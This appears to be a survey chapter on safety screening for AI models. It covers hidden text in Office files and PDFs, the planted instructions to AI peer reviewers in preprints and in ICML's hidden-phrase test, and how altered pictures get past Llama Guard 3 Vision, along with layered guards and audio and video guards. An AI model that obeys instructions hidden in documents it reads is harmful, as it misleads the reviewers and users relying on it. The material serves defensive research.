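Ordinary Office files also contain plenty of text that a page doesn't show. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a budget spreadsheet that stores a total of 1,000,000 but displays it as $1,000, because its number format shows amounts in thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors in the study returned 1,000,000. Three current models that received such text accepted the larger figure every time.

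Across ten extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, Li found 19 places where at least one extractor returned text that people don't see by default and 12 where at least one dropped text that they do see. A safety screen can't just reject files with such features, because many real files have them. In a sample of 2,229 real files, 71% of presentations had speaker notes, 56% of Word documents had footers, and 7% of spreadsheets had a number format that materially changed a value.

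Li's defence, Prism, rebuilds what a person would see. It applies the Office format's rules about what is visible and how numbers appear, which takes about half a millisecond per file. Those rules leave some questions open, such as the order in which a person would read the text boxes on a slide. For these cases, Prism displays the file with two different programs, has a vision model read both pictures, and reports any disagreement. This takes about 12 seconds, and almost every presentation needs it.

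Prism recovered the human version in all 28 extra test files, though Li also designed these. When Prism checked another extractor's output instead of replacing it, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%), but several of those contained real differences, such as text beyond the edge of a slide. The fast part doesn't yet handle PowerPoint text or spreadsheet charts, and very small print remains a problem because there is no rule for when it becomes too small for a person to read.

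The screen and the model can also read an image differently, even with no parser involved. If the screen receives a thumbnail and the model receives the full-size photograph, small writing may be legible only to the model. Shrinking can also make a large shape easier to recognise than the details that form it. *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art* (2026) reports that what vision models recognise in pictures made of typed characters depends strongly on resolution, and that the threshold differs between models. Resizing every image to one standard size therefore wouldn't guarantee that a guard model and the main model recognise the same thing. Ordinary preprocessing may not help much either. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), attacks with images whose meaning changes with scale succeeded 68% of the time without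 a defence and 67% to 69% after preprocessing.

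## Hidden instructions in conference papers: ICML 2026

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that some researchers were hiding text in the PDFs of their own papers to influence the reviews. According to The Japan Times, it had found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 papers from 14 universities in eight countries, in white text or extremely small type. The papers were preprints, which authors post online, often before peer review. The instructions would affect a review only if the reviewer gave the file to a language model and asked for an assessment.

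### Authors' instructions to AI reviewers

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, counted 18 preprints with hidden prompts. Ten contained a plain demand for a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three had an outline for the review to follow, with four strengths to praise and a few minor, easily fixed weaknesses. Many of the prompts were identical, so Lin suspects that authors copied them from one another.

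The true number is probably higher, because Lin searched public preprints for known phrases, and authors could have removed an instruction before posting their paper. He found none in published, peer-reviewed papers at the time. The practice was still going on in November 2026, when Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) described an instruction in a preprint's figure, in tiny type that matched the graph's colour. Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in papers, found it by searching the PDF for the word "ignore". He said the journal version doesn't contain the text box with the instruction.

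Lin cites earlier experiments in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In his own test, however, hidden instructions made no difference when he explicitly asked the model for critical comments.

The Decoder reported that a professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and said that one paper would be withdrawn, while Waseda University in Tokyo defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI. Lin doesn't accept this defence, because the instructions all helped the author, and an author who only wanted to expose such reviewers could have told the model to review a different paper. But he suggested that journals hide harmless instructions of their own to detect unauthorised AI use.

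### How the ICML test worked

The organisers of ICML 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning, did much the same. The conference had 24,661 submitted papers and 17,886 reviewers, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study co-written by several of the organisers. One of the conference's two reviewing policies banned language models entirely. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge the work.

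In the main track, the organisers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. The review form in ICML's instructions also required reviewers to confirm that they had followed their assigned policy, and warned that their own papers could be rejected if they breached it.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers' own account, describe the test:

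1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. They drew two phrases at random for each paper.
3. They added hidden text to the paper's PDF, instructing any language model to include both phrases in its review.
4. They searched the submitted reviews for the phrases.
5. A person checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the hidden text.

In experiments shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. The organisers thought the rate might depend on how a model reads the PDF, which fits Liu and Ming's finding that the same model can receive different text through different services.

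The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The organisers deleted those reviews and dismissed the 51 reviewers who had used a model in more than half of their reviews. The flagged reviewers included 398 reciprocal reviewers, who had to review because they had submitted a paper. The organisers rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions.

### Why a chance match is unlikely

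With penalties this severe, the organisers needed to be nearly certain that no honest reviewer would be flagged, and a single phrase from a short list would not have given them that certainty. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method on which ICML based its test. One version instructs the model to open its review with a phrase selected from a list of 1,200. A person has at most a 1 in 1,200 chance of using that opening by coincidence, but ICML had about 53,000 reviews under the ban, so as many as 44 honest reviews could have matched.

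Two phrases from a dictionary of 170,000 can form

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion pairs.

Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of drawing any particular pair at less than one in ten billion. The chance of wrongly flagging a review is higher, because a person may happen to use several phrases from the dictionary. A review with ten of them contains 45 pairs, so its chance of a false match is 45 in 14.4 billion, or about one in 320 million. Across 53,000 such reviews, the chance of at least one false match, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate, would be about 0.02%. The organisers calculated 0.01% for the actual conference. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would have wrongly flagged about 53 reviews if everyone had been honest.

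Drawing the phrases at random also protects people whose writing resembles a model's. A detector that looks for typical AI wording may flag such a person repeatedly. In ICML's test, a reviewer's favourite phrases matter only if the organisers draw them for that paper. Rao and colleagues can therefore limit the error rate without making assumptions about how people write.

The calculation accounts only for coincidental matches, so the organisers also needed the manual check. When a review matches, they say only that the reviewer used a model at some point. A match doesn't show that the model wrote the whole review.

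### What the flagged reviews show

The test could flag a review written with a model only if the reviewer gave the PDF to an assistant, the assistant's software passed the hidden text to the model, the model followed the instruction, and the reviewer left both phrases in the review. This happened hundreds of times outside a laboratory, with assistants the reviewers had chosen. The test also flagged nearly 1,000 more reviews under the permissive policy, about 2.9% of some 34,000, though the organisers took no action on those. They didn't say which assistants the reviewers had used, but presumably most were popular ones.

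Liu and Ming had already shown that text hidden in a PDF could reach commercial models, but their hidden text contained false statements rather than instructions. At ICML, models followed instructions that their users had probably never seen.

A request to include two phrases in a review contains nothing harmful, so a harm filter could correctly let it through.

The case also provides little evidence of how often a model would obey a dangerous hidden instruction. Adding two phrases to a review doesn't conflict with the request for a review or with anything a model has learned to refuse. A model might be more likely to resist an instruction to reveal private data, as happened with the demands for praise in Lin's test when he asked for criticism. The 795 reviews can't be turned into a success rate because nobody knows how many reviewers gave a PDF to an assistant.

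### Undetected use

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the test was "not a difficult measure to circumvent", especially since people knew about it for almost the entire review period. They think it may have caught only the most careless use, in which a reviewer uploads the PDF and pastes the answer into the review.

To estimate how many reviewers broke the ban, Kim and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey after the conference and put a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial classifier that detects AI-generated text.

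| Method | What it measured under the ban | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | Reviews containing both phrases | About 1.5% of 53,000 reviews |
| Survey | Reviewers who said they had used a language model | 22.5% of 732 respondents |
| Pangram | Reviews classified as AI-generated or mixed | 47.8%, estimated from a sample |

The survey excluded reviewers the organisers had already caught. If its respondents were typical, roughly 2,400 others used a model despite the ban, nearly five times the number caught. But only about 7% of all reviewers answered the survey, and those who broke the ban may have been less willing to take part or to admit it.

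The three results also measure different things. A reviewer who wrote a review alone and then had a model polish it would have broken the ban, and Pangram might have classified the review as mixed. But the hidden phrases couldn't have appeared in the review if the reviewer never gave the model the PDF. Pangram also makes mistakes, and Kim and colleagues treat its classifications as imperfect estimates. The number of undetected users is unknown but probably much larger than the number detected.

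The ICML test therefore has very few false positives but probably low recall. That trade-off is reasonable for a test that leads to punishment, where a false accusation is worse than a missed offender, but it would be a poor one for a safety screen that has to stop most harmful requests.

### The dispute over hidden text

arg min's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post on the ICML case, calls the test a "sting operation" and objects that the organisers began by assuming everyone was cheating. It predicts that reviewers will check for hidden text the following year, and argues that such enforcement leaves an overloaded review system as bad as before.

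Agarwal and colleagues see the test as a way to protect trust, because the reviewers had broken a rule they had explicitly agreed to. This is a strong reply to the charge of unfairness, particularly since no main-track reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy was put under the ban, but it doesn't address the complaint about the system as a whole.

It is less clear whether the ban improves decisions. In a randomised trial, Kim and colleagues took 1,686 papers whose authors had accepted either policy and moved them to the one that banned models. Reviewers accepted 27.0% of these papers, compared with 26.5% of those that stayed under the permissive policy, and average scores were almost identical. Many reviewers ignored the ban, so the trial measures the effect of the policy, not of using a model. Still, it gives the organisers little evidence that enforcement improves decisions.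 Their case rests more on keeping promises and respecting authors who don't want reviewers to give their papers to a model.

NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, also put hidden instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that NeurIPS bars reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because this breaches confidentiality, but lets them use chatbots for background research.

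Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, told The Transmitter that he noticed hidden instructions after converting a paper to a Word file. He assumed the authors had added them and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection after finding similar text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it online, but he worried that other reviewers might reject papers for the same reason. The NeurIPS committee said it was telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise individual papers, but this doesn't help authors whose reviewers never ask about it.

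ICML had a rule that reduced this risk. It banned authors from planting hidden instructions and told reviewers who suspected them to report the paper and review the rest as normal. In February 2026, ICML added that it would not penalise authors for instructions that only tried to detect AI use.

Auer also argued that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship between reviewers and organisers. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden instructions a "poor mechanism" that wouldn't solve peer review's larger problems. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair and a co-developer of the method, said researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of people pasting in AI-generated reviews.

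The Transmitter's examples of the NeurIPS phrases include "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. Atito said she found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in her own. If the phrases were also the same in every paper, ICML's error rate wouldn't apply to NeurIPS, because a reviewer who often used them could match every time. Shah had shared his method with the NeurIPS team, so the phrases may well have varied. The committee declined to discuss the details, saying doing so would make the test less effective.

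Better protection against prompt injection would also weaken these tests, because an assistant that ignored every hidden instruction in a document would ignore the organisers' two phrases as well as an author's demand for praise. Some respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey praised ICML's test but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around it. Another suggestion in the survey was for conferences to give reviewers an approved language model and log its use. This would not require hidden text, but the logs would not show whether reviewers had used other models.

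## Screening the request or the answer: Llama Guard 3 Vision

A safety screen can check the model's answer as well as the request, or instead of it. ICML's organisers did something similar when they searched finished reviews, because they never saw what reviewers typed into their chatbots. Checking the answer avoids part of the difficulty with pictures and recordings. If a photograph leads a chatbot to explain how to commit a crime, the explanation is usually ordinary text, which a filter can read even if it can't read the photograph.

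In November 2024 Meta published a guard model that could screen either the request or the answer in conversations about pictures. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) reports how well it did each. Meta has since released a successor, so the model is mainly of historical interest, but the paper is an early measurement of one multimodal guard model on both tasks.

### What the guard receives and returns

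The guard is itself a language model. Meta made it by giving further training to the 11-billion-parameter vision version of Llama 3.2, one of its openly downloadable models. For each check, the guard receives four things:

1. A policy, which is a numbered list of up to 13 kinds of harm, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy violations.
2. The task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the model's.
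3. The conversation, including the user's picture.
4. The format for the verdict.

Llama Guard 3 Vision returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the numbers of the violated categories. When it classifies an answer, it also receives the picture and the request, which matters for short answers such as "yes, that would work" that mean little without the picture. It accepts only one picture per conversation, and Meta optimised it for English.

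The privacy category shows why an operator might want to screen the answer. If a user uploads a photograph and asks "Do you know the person in the image?", the model can decline or try to name the person. Meta trained the guard to flag any answer that tries to identify a real person, whether or not the name is correct. The request is the same either way, so only the answer shows whether the model broke the rule.

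Meta used 22,500 examples to train the guard on requests and 40,034 to train it on answers. People wrote requests to go with pictures, and Meta's own Llama models wrote harmless and harmful answers. Because those models would normally refuse to write harmful answers, Meta used jailbreaks to get them. A person or Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, labelled each example. Meta also added text-only examples from an earlier guard, with dummy images attached.

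During training, Meta randomly removed categories that an example didn't violate and shuffled the numbering of the rest. This taught the guard to follow the policy it is given instead of a memorised list, so an operator can leave out a category that doesn't suit its service.

### Why answers were easier to judge

On Meta's internal tests, the guard did much better with answers than with requests.

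| What the guard judged | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.891 | 0.623 | 0.052 | 0.733 |
| Answers | 0.961 | 0.916 | 0.016 | 0.938 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision missed 37.7% of harmful requests but only 8.4% of harmful answers. If one item in 100 were harmful, precision (the share of flagged items that are actually harmful) would drop to about 11% for requests and 37% for answers.

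Meta explains that a request about a picture is often ambiguous. Its example is "how do I buy this" typed beside a picture of several objects. If the objects are a bicycle and a bag of illegal drugs, the guard can't determine which one the user means, even if it reads every word and recognises both objects. A better vision encoder wouldn't solve this, because a careful person couldn't tell either. The model answering the request also has to pick an object, but its answer will usually show which one it picked. Meta recommends screening the answer in such cases.

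Na (2026) makes the related argument in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* that the evidence of harm is usually explicit in the response itself. The judgement then depends mostly on text the guard can read, and less on inferring intent.

GPT-4o's results on the same tests partly support Meta's explanation. When Meta prompted GPT-4o to act as a guard, it caught a larger share of harmful requests (84.3%) than of harmful answers (78.8%). But it also flagged 48.5% of harmless requests, against 24.3% of harmless answers, so it was better at telling harmful from harmless in answers than in requests. GPT-4o sometimes declined to classify an example, and Meta counted this as "unsafe", which probably raised both its recall and its false positive rate.

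The gap nearly disappears in text-only guards. *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced Meta's first guard, reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.945 for requests and 0.953 for answers. *GuardReasoner* (2025) reports that its own guard has average F1 scores of 81.1% for requests and 81.2% for answers. These are different models and tests, but the results would fit with ambiguous pictures causing most of the gap.

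Another possible cause is that Meta trained the guard on nearly twice as many answers as requests. The guard may also have learned to recognise the style of the test answers. The harmful answers in its training data came from Llama models responding to jailbreaks, and Meta may have produced the test answers in the same way, but it doesn't describe how it built the test set.

Even the scores for screening answers varied by category. F1 was 0.995 for indiscriminate weapons and 0.947 for sexual content, but only 0.698 for child exploitation, so an operator can't assume that a high overall score applies to the harm it most wants to block.

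### A worst-case test with altered pictures

Using 100 harmful conversations that included pictures, Meta also tested whether altering a picture could make the guard return the wrong verdict. The testers had full access to the guard's internals, which is realistic because anyone can download the model. They also knew the harmful answer in advance, which a real attacker often wouldn't, because a working screen would have hidden it.

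| Picture | Harmful requests passed as safe | Harmful answers passed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 21% | 6% |
| Slightly altered | 70% | 22% |
| Altered without limit | 82% | 27% |

Slight changes to the picture defeated the request check most of the time. The answer check got worse too, but it still caught nearly three-quarters of harmful answers when the testers could change the picture without limit. Chi and colleagues conclude that the guard classifies answers mainly based on the answer itself and is largely unaffected by attempts to interfere through the request.

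In a second test, on 100 text-only conversations, the answer check was about as easy to fool as the request check when the testers could alter the text being checked. Altering the request raised the share of harmful requests that passed from 4% to 72%, but raised the share of harmful answers that passed only from 16% to 30%. When the testers altered the answer instead, 75% of harmful answers passed. The answer check's advantage is therefore that users can't normally edit the model's answer. An attacker who could reliably control the model's wording would remove much of that advantage, though Chi and colleagues consider this much harder.

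The test used 100 conversations, so the true rate behind a result of 22% could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 31%. That is too imprecise to tell whether unlimited changes to the picture weakened the answer check more than slight ones did. The sample was probably also easier than Meta's main test. The guard missed 21% of the sample's unaltered requests, compared with 37.7% in the main test, and that difference is too large to be explained by chance.

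Meta recommends using both checks. For safety-critical services, it suggests limiting the use of images or adding a text-only safeguard.

### The arithmetic of two checks

With both checks on, a harmful answer reaches the user only if the guard misses the request and then misses the answer. If the two misses are independent, this happens in 3.2% of harmful exchanges (0.377 × 0.084). But if the guard misses the request every time it misses the answer, the rate is 8.4%, the same as with the answer check alone.

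Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses,

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

With Meta's figures, a correlation of 0.2 gives a joint miss rate of 5.9%. The correlation can't exceed 0.39, because the guard misses so many more requests than answers. At 0.39, the joint miss rate is 8.4% and the request check adds nothing, even though that correlation might look like a moderate overlap.

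False positives also accumulate. If the errors are independent, at least one of the checks flags 1 − (0.948 × 0.984) = 6.7% of harmless exchanges. If the request check also flags every harmless exchange that the answer check flags, the figure is 5.2%.

Here is what those rates would mean for 10,000 exchanges of which 100 are harmful, in both the request and the answer:

| Checks in use | Harmful exchanges missed | Harmless exchanges flagged |
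|---|---|---|
| Request only | 38 | 515 |
| Answer only | 8 | 158 |
| Both, with independent errors | 3 | 665 |

Adding the request check to the answer check stops about five more harmful exchanges and flags about 507 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile for the most serious harms. For milder ones, an operator might prefer to use the answer check alone, or to examine flagged requests more closely instead of blocking them.

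This calculation can't predict how a real system would perform, because Meta measured the two recalls on different items. Its published rates imply that about 41% of the items in the request test were harmful, compared with about 30% in the answer test. Harmful requests often get harmless refusals, and the 37.7% miss rate includes those requests, so the rate for requests that would produce a harmful answer could be higher or lower.

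Meta ran both checks on the 100 conversations with pictures, so it could have counted how many passed both, but it didn't publish that number. If the errors on the unaltered versions were independent, about one conversation would have passed both checks, and with complete overlap, six would have. The figures for altered pictures can't be multiplied in the same way, because a picture that gets past the request check may not be the one that gets past the answer check. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that separate attacks on two safeguards don't show how often one input would get past both.

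The two checks on OpenAI's image generator were nearly independent, but one screened the prompt and the other screened the finished picture. Llama Guard 3 Vision receives the same request and picture whether it is screening the request or the answer, so its two verdicts could easily be less independent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that systems with several safeguards refused more harmless prompts than the individual results suggested. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older text model, and tested them on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. Tested one at a time, the safeguards refused 60 different prompts between them. If each safeguard's refusals had been independent of the others', the expected total would have been 81. The complete system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself.

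On harmful requests, the six safeguards other than the guard model let 57% of attacks succeed when they ran together, compared with the 47% predicted from their individual results. Two of the seven safeguards altered the prompt or the model's instructions, which changed what the rest of the system received. Two checks that only read a conversation shouldn't interfere with each other like this, so the arithmetic above is more reliable for them, but the whole system still needs to be tested.

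### Errors the guard may share with the model

Meta built Llama Guard 3 Vision from Llama 3.2, so the two may have the same gaps in knowledge. If they do, an operator that uses the guard to screen Llama 3.2 may miss requests that the model also fails to refuse.

A shared origin can also help a guard screen pictures, because a guard that processes a picture the same way as the model is less likely to miss writing that the model can read. But the guard may also share the model's mistakes about what a picture means. A guard built from GPT-4V, for example, might have missed, as GPT-4V did, that hate groups use the Templar Cross.

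Tests of general knowledge show that related models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. When Llama 3.2 90B Vision and its text-only relative Llama 3.1 70B were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of their shared errors. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors. Choosing a guard from another company therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

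These percentages can't be used directly in the formula for two checks. Agreement on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is informative because there are several wrong answers to choose from, but two guards that both miss a harmful item always agree, since "safe" is the only wrong verdict. The relevant measure for screening is how often both guards miss the same items.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of its 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models were often wrong together, and a vote couldn't correct that. A safety system usually blocks if either check flags a problem, so it needs only one correct verdict to catch harmful content and would lose less from shared errors than a vote does. It would also have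 every check's false positives.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment is the closest available test of whether a guard and a model fail on the same prompts. They gave the same 800 adversarial prompts to Vicuna with no safeguards and to a system with an 8-billion-parameter guard model. The guard blocked 786. The published rates imply that Vicuna gave a harmful answer to about 11 of the 14 that got through (79%), compared with 73.5% of all 800. If the guard tended to miss the prompts on which the model failed, the rate among those 14 should be clearly higher than the overall rate. Fourteen prompts are too few to establish whether it is, and Llama Guard 3 Vision's pairing with Llama 3.2 might behave differently.

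The same study suggests that some requests are hard for every safeguard. Among the safeguards other than the guard model, the average correlation between failures was 0.585. It fell to 0.171 after Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how easily each kind of harmful request succeeded against the unprotected model. No pair of safeguards failed together measurably more often than two separate runs of the same attack with no safeguard. If this also applies to images, replacing the guard with one from another family would remove only some of the shared failures, because ambiguous or unusual requests would still be difficult for both.

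A guard that judges both the request and the answer can also repeat its own mistakes. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) replaced answers with a blank and found that guards in the Llama Guard family still based their verdicts heavily on the request. A blank answer can't be harmful, so the guards were in effect judging the request a second time. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers Southeast Asian languages, likewise found that a harmful request made guards more likely to flag even a safe answer. Output screening may therefore block a polite refusal to a harmful request, which is the answer the operator wants the user to see.

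Correcting this tendency can cause new errors. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a guard for answers, first tried relabelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points, apparently because the guard had begun to treat whole topics as safe. The paper then paired every safe answer with an unsafe answer to the same prompt, similar in length and vocabulary, so that the guard had to learn from the answer rather than the request.

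Meta's test with altered pictures suggests that Llama Guard 3 Vision depended less on the request than those text guards did. The request still had some influence, since changing only the picture raised the share of missed answers from 6% to 22%.

### Llama Guard 4 and later tests

Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes the successor, released in April 2025, as a 12-billion-parameter guard that accepts several pictures at once and replaces both the vision guard and its text-only counterpart. Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, and it uses the same vision encoder as Scout and the larger Maverick, so guard and model are still closely related.

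In Meta's newer test of screening answers about a single picture, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 41% and a false positive rate of 9%. Its recall was 10 percentage points higher than Llama Guard 3 Vision's, so the older model caught only about 31% of harmful answers. In 2024, Meta had reported 91.6% for Llama Guard 3 Vision. The newer test gives each of the 13 harm categories equal weight, which could lower the average if the model was weak in the rarer ones, but that alone can hardly explain such a large drop. The new test items must have been much harder or very different.

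Other researchers have also tested Llama Guard 3 Vision. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) and *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on answers about pictures, while *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) tested it on records containing a question, a model's reasoning and its answer.

| Test of Llama Guard 3 Vision | F1 for answers or full records |
|---|---|
| Meta's internal test, 2024 | 93.8% |
| Meta's later internal test, single pictures | About 30% |
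| SPA-VL, in *GuardReasoner-VL* | 41.4% |
| BeaverTails-V, in Wang and colleagues | 34.4% |
| SafeAtlas-Bench, in Wang and colleagues | 55.5% |
| Full records, in *GuardTrace-VL* | 73.3% |

No later result comes close to the first. Outside researchers may apply a different policy from the one Meta trained the guard to follow, and some of the test labels may be wrong. When HaloGuard's developers reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an early version of their guard, they attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to disagreements about policy. Problems on that scale could explain some of the differences, but not a fall from 94% to about 30% in Meta's own tests.

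It is less clear whether answers are still easier to judge than requests. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Llama Guard 3 Vision's average F1 on outside image tests was 25.2% for requests and 37.3% for answers. But the request average includes scores of zero on two sets of pictures without text, which Meta had said the model wasn't meant to classify. On the two collections that supplied both requests and answers, the model scored higher on requests, with 37.9% against 34.4% for answers in BeaverTails-V and 52.5% against 40.3% in SPA-VL.

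Nearly all the newer guards in that study also scored higher on requests from those collections. However, Wang and colleagues describe the requests in both collections as unsafe by design. If the tests used no harmless requests, a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100% on them. Some of the answers were safe, so the guards could lose points there for false positives. The comparison is therefore biased towards requests and can't show that Meta was wrong.

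SafeAtlas-Bench contains both safe and unsafe items for each task. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 50.6% on its requests and 55.5% on its answers, a much smaller gap than the 20 points Meta reported. Of the ten multimodal guards from other developers, six did better on answers, three did better on requests, and one tied. Llama Guard 4 did better on answers by one of the largest margins, 74.3% to 61.1%, but it was one of the three models that supplied the labels, so its score partly measures agreement with itself.

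*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards on text alone and found that the balance between missed harm and false positives varied widely. PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of harmless ones, so a request check doesn't have to miss more than a third of harmful requests, at least when there are no images. An operator needs to test its own guard as both a request check and an answer check on the same conversations.

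In 2025, Meta found that in some internal tests of complete systems, screening requests with Llama Guard 4 reduced harmful output more than screening answers did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more. It published no figures. Despite the apparent conflict, this finding is compatible with Meta's earlier advice. Blocking many requests prevents harmful answers, including some that an answer check would have missed, but it also prevents safe answers to difficult questions. Screening only the answer gives the model a chance to handle those questions well.

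Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model, designed to work with the Llama 4 line. Meta's newer models are called Muse, and The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that the company released a downloadable one in August 2026. An operator can still use Llama Guard 4 with a newer model that reads images. The two might then make fewer of the same mistakes, but the guard could also miss small text that a model with a better vision encoder can read.

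## Guard models that take in images, audio and video directly

Llama Guard 4 screens text and images. An operator whose model also accepts audio and video needs another way to screen those, and could use a single guard for all four input types. Two research teams have published such guards, OmniGuard in December 2025 and GuardReasoner-Omni in February 2026. Both take in images and audio without OCR or a transcript, and write an explanation with each verdict.

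### How the two guards work

Both teams further trained Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, in two sizes, with about 3 billion (3B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters. Like the multimodal models in the first section, each guard has encoders that feed one language model, so its input, s(x), can include a tone of voice or a scene as well as words.

A guard model's input can still contain less information than the main model's. During training, GuardReasoner-Omni received one video frame per second, up to 128 frames, and each frame had at most about 50,000 pixels, equivalent to a 224 by 224 square. A still image could have 32 times as many pixels. The guard may therefore be unable to read handwriting in a video that it could read in a photograph.

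*GuardReasoner-Omni* describes a training set of 181,000 samples. In *MULTI2AV-SAFETY*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) reused about half of it in the original proportions, which by their counts were 59% text, 19% video, 13% images and 9% audio. OmniGuard's training set of more than 210,000 samples was also mostly text.

The existing safety collections had labels but no explanations, so both teams used larger models to write them. For GuardReasoner-Omni, this took three rounds:

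1. A larger model received an example with its correct labels and wrote out reasoning that led to them.
2. A judge model checked that the reasoning was consistent and covered everything harmful in the example.
3. The first model corrected any faults the judge had found.

The developers discarded an example if it still failed after three attempts. They then trained the guard to write its reasoning before its verdicts. Zhu and colleagues also gave their larger models the correct labels, but they describe no such check. In both cases, the explanation justifies an answer that the model writing it was given in advance. A guard trained on these explanations may learn to write equally plausible ones for wrong verdicts.

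### A reward for correct and concise verdicts

OmniGuard's training stopped there, but GuardReasoner-Omni also went through reinforcement learning, in which the guard attempts the same example several times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The developers used only examples that the guard got right on some but not all of eight attempts, because it would have learned little from the rest.

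The score for each attempt is

R = f × (A − P).

Here f is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. A is the accuracy score, with half a point for the correct verdict on the request and half a point for the correct verdict on the answer. P is a penalty for length. If both verdicts are correct and the output is L tokens long,

P = 0.4 × tanh(max(0, L − 250) / 250).

If either verdict is wrong, P is zero.

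| Verdicts | Length in tokens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 250 or fewer | 1.00 |
| Both correct | 500 | 0.70 |
| Both correct | 1,000 | 0.60 |
| One correct | Any | 0.50 |
| Neither correct | Any | 0 |

The length penalty can't exceed 0.4, so a long output with two correct verdicts always scores higher than a short output with one. Length also doesn't lower the score on an example the guard gets wrong.

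For the 7B guard, this stage cut the average output from 280 tokens to 177 and raised F1 from 85.4% to 86.4% on requests and from 71.8% to 72.9% on answers. Reinforcement learning without the length penalty gave almost the same F1 (86.1% and 73.1%) but left the output at 280 tokens, so more than a third of the original text was unnecessary for this performance.

### Scores by modality

| Input | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | OmniGuard 7B |
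|---|---|---|
| Text | 82.0% | 77.2% |
| Images, with or without text | 92.4% | 75.2% |
| Video, with or without text | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| Audio, with or without text | 86.0% | 65.8% |

The table gives average F1 scores for judging requests or other input. The two teams chose different test sets and averaged them differently, so these scores don't show which guard is better. Of the three image collections both teams used, GuardReasoner-Omni did much better on UnsafeBench (81.7% against about 72%), while OmniGuard did slightly better on VLGuard and LlavaGuard.

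GuardReasoner-Omni's 92.4% average for images overstates its performance. Nearly half of the test items came from SPA-VL, which also supplied training data. The model scored 99.6% on SPA-VL's requests, which, as the last section noted, are unsafe by design. Without SPA-VL, its image average drops to 85.8%. On images without accompanying text, it scores 78.2%, less than three points above GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier guard that handles only text and images.

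On average, GuardReasoner-Omni performed worst on video. The 7B guard scored 95.9% on XD-Violence, a collection of violent scenes, but 57.9% on SafeSora, which pairs written requests with generated clips. It correctly classified 57% of a collection of genuine and debunked user videos, compared with 80% for SafeWatch, a specialised video guard.

The lowest score on any single test was for audio. GuardReasoner-Omni scored about 100% on two collections of spoken harmful requests but 45.4% on MuTox, a multilingual collection of speech labelled for toxicity. OmniGuard scored 43.7% on the English part of MuTox. In the half of the training data that Jiang and colleagues reused, about 16% of the MuTox recordings were harmful. If the test recordings are similar, flagging everything would score 27%, so both guards do better than that but are still unreliable. GuardReasoner-Omni's audio average is still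 high because MuTox supplied only 15% of its audio test items.

### Do guards that take in pictures do better?

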